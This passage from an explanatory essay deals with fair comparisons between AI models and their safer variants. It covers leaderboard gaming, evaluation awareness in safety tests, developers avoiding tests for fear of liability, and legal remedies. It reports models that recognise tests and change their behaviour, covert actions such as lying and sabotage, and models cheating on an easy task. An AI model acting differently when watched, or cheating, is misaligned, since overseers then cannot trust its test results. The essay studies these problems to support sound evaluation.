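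The size of the advantage remains uncertain. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena says they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. LMArena's own figure of 11 points is a more believable estimate of the gain from luck alone, although both sides have an interest in the result. LMArena runs the leaderboard, and several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

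LMArena also argued that helping companies find their best model is good. Willison objected that if companies can withdraw poor scores unseen, the public loses useful information about how well those companies are doing. In a dispute over feasibility, the withdrawn scores may matter most. One of the other 26 variants could have been almost as popular as the released model and much safer, and nobody outside the company would know.

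A published score may also come from a different model than the one on sale. When Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, users were puzzled because it did not seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats TechCrunch's possible explanation that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

### When a model recognises the test

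Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in them roughly as it does with real users. Researchers call a model's ability to tell when it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. It can distort a comparison if one of the two models has more of it or reacts to it more strongly.

In Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo and OpenAI trained models to follow rules against covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging work. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the share of samples in which o3 mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and further experiments showed that reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less likely. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* acknowledges that this may have confounded the result.

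If these percentages all cover the same mix of tests, openly stated awareness of being tested cannot explain most of the improvement. Even if every remaining covert action came from a sample with no mention of a test, the rate in those samples would be about 0.4%, down from at least 11% before the training.

A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models. In each, a linear probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of every model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score barely correlated with what the model wrote. An expert therefore cannot rule out evaluation awareness by searching a transcript for the word "test". According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of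 a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

One sentence in the prompt can change which conclusion a comparison supports. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task that made cheating easy. Some runs began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The last column gives the newer model's reduction in cheating, calculated from the two rates.

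| Prompt | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 40% |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 87% |

Only the second reduction passes the one-half threshold for proving causation, so a claimant would want to include the line in the prompt, and a developer would want to omit it. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

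Evaluation awareness does not always make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a false one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions, so a variant can fail because it misunderstood the test's purpose.

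*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) draws a similar distinction for harmful requests. A model is more likely to comply when it thinks the user is testing what it can do, but may not be when it thinks the user is testing what it will refuse.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Telling the models that the situation was real reduced compliance at least as much as mentioning a grader, so they were not simply behaving better for an examiner.

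The choice of grader also affected the results. An AI judge found statistically significant effects in 21 of 140 comparisons, while a program that searched for keywords found them in one. A party that wanted to hide the effect of framing could use the keyword program and call it the more objective method.

Removing evaluation awareness from a model is difficult. One method, *steering*, shifts the model's internal signals away from the pattern that researchers associate with tests. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that this may also change the signals that make the model refuse. If the steered model then gives more harmful answers, either change could be the cause.

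Developers should at least report how much evaluation awareness affects their results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked a substantive choice to such awareness in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, an expert comparing the two models' audit results cannot tell how much of any difference would remain in ordinary use.

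### When a test becomes evidence against the tester

These precautions only help if somebody runs the comparison, and a developer's lawyers may advise against running it because the results could help a future claimant. Engineers who run it anyway could report the results only in conversation, delete the variant afterwards, or work under a lawyer's direction to try to keep the results confidential. It is hard to know how often this happens, because it leaves little trace.

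The deterrent also biases which tests exist. A developer has a reason to test a safety measure it expects to have a high cost, because that result would help its defence, and a reason not to test one it expects to have a low cost. The results on record may therefore overstate the cost of safety, even if every team did honest work.

Legislators could require developers to compare each major release with at least one safer variant and to keep the weights, questions and results for as long as an injured person may sue. The weights would be easy to store, since a trillion of them at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But a developer could satisfy a vague duty with a variant designed to fail, so the law would have to set a minimum, such as requiring the developer to test any safety measure it already uses in another product.

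Another option is to protect developers that test voluntarily. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep the results out of a lawsuit, but only if it acts to correct any possible violation it finds. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer that found a safer variant only if it released that variant. But people hurt by the earlier version would lose some of their best evidence. A narrower rule could protect a report that the developer gives to a regulator while still letting courts order tests of the variant itself.

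Courts can also draw an *adverse inference*, assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this for lost electronic records if the party had a duty to keep them, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and intended to deprive the other side of them. The rule could apply to test results that a developer deleted, but not to a test it never ran.

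Extending the inference to tests that were never run would give developers more reason to run them, but after an injury a claimant can always name another test. It would be fairer to limit the inference to affordable tests that, before the release, a regulator had listed or the developer had promised to run. Even then, a jury would not know how the missing test would have come out, so the inference would be more of a penalty than a measurement.

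Requiring developers to run a short list of tests, and drawing an inference against them when a test is missing, would probably work better than either measure alone. Developers would still need some protection for voluntary tests, or they might run only the tests on the list.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Register the plan before anyone sees results. It should name the models, tests, grader and largest acceptable loss, so that neither side can choose them to fit the scores.
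2. Give both models equal tuning budgets, count earlier work, and log every attempt. This prevents comparisons with a neglected baseline or a half-finished variant.
3. Report every variant and every test, including abandoned ones, so that nobody can publish only the luckiest variant or the most expensive one.
4. Let both sides choose tests, include the users most likely to lose something, and keep the questions from anyone training the models. This prevents tests that are too easy, missing groups of users, and training on the test.
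5. Test the exact versions that users would get, under several framings, and score what the models do as well as what they write. This guards against substitute models, evaluation awareness and hidden shortcuts like those in Google's training run.
6. Have an independent group rerun the comparison with new questions, to catch mistakes and choices that the first team did not disclose.
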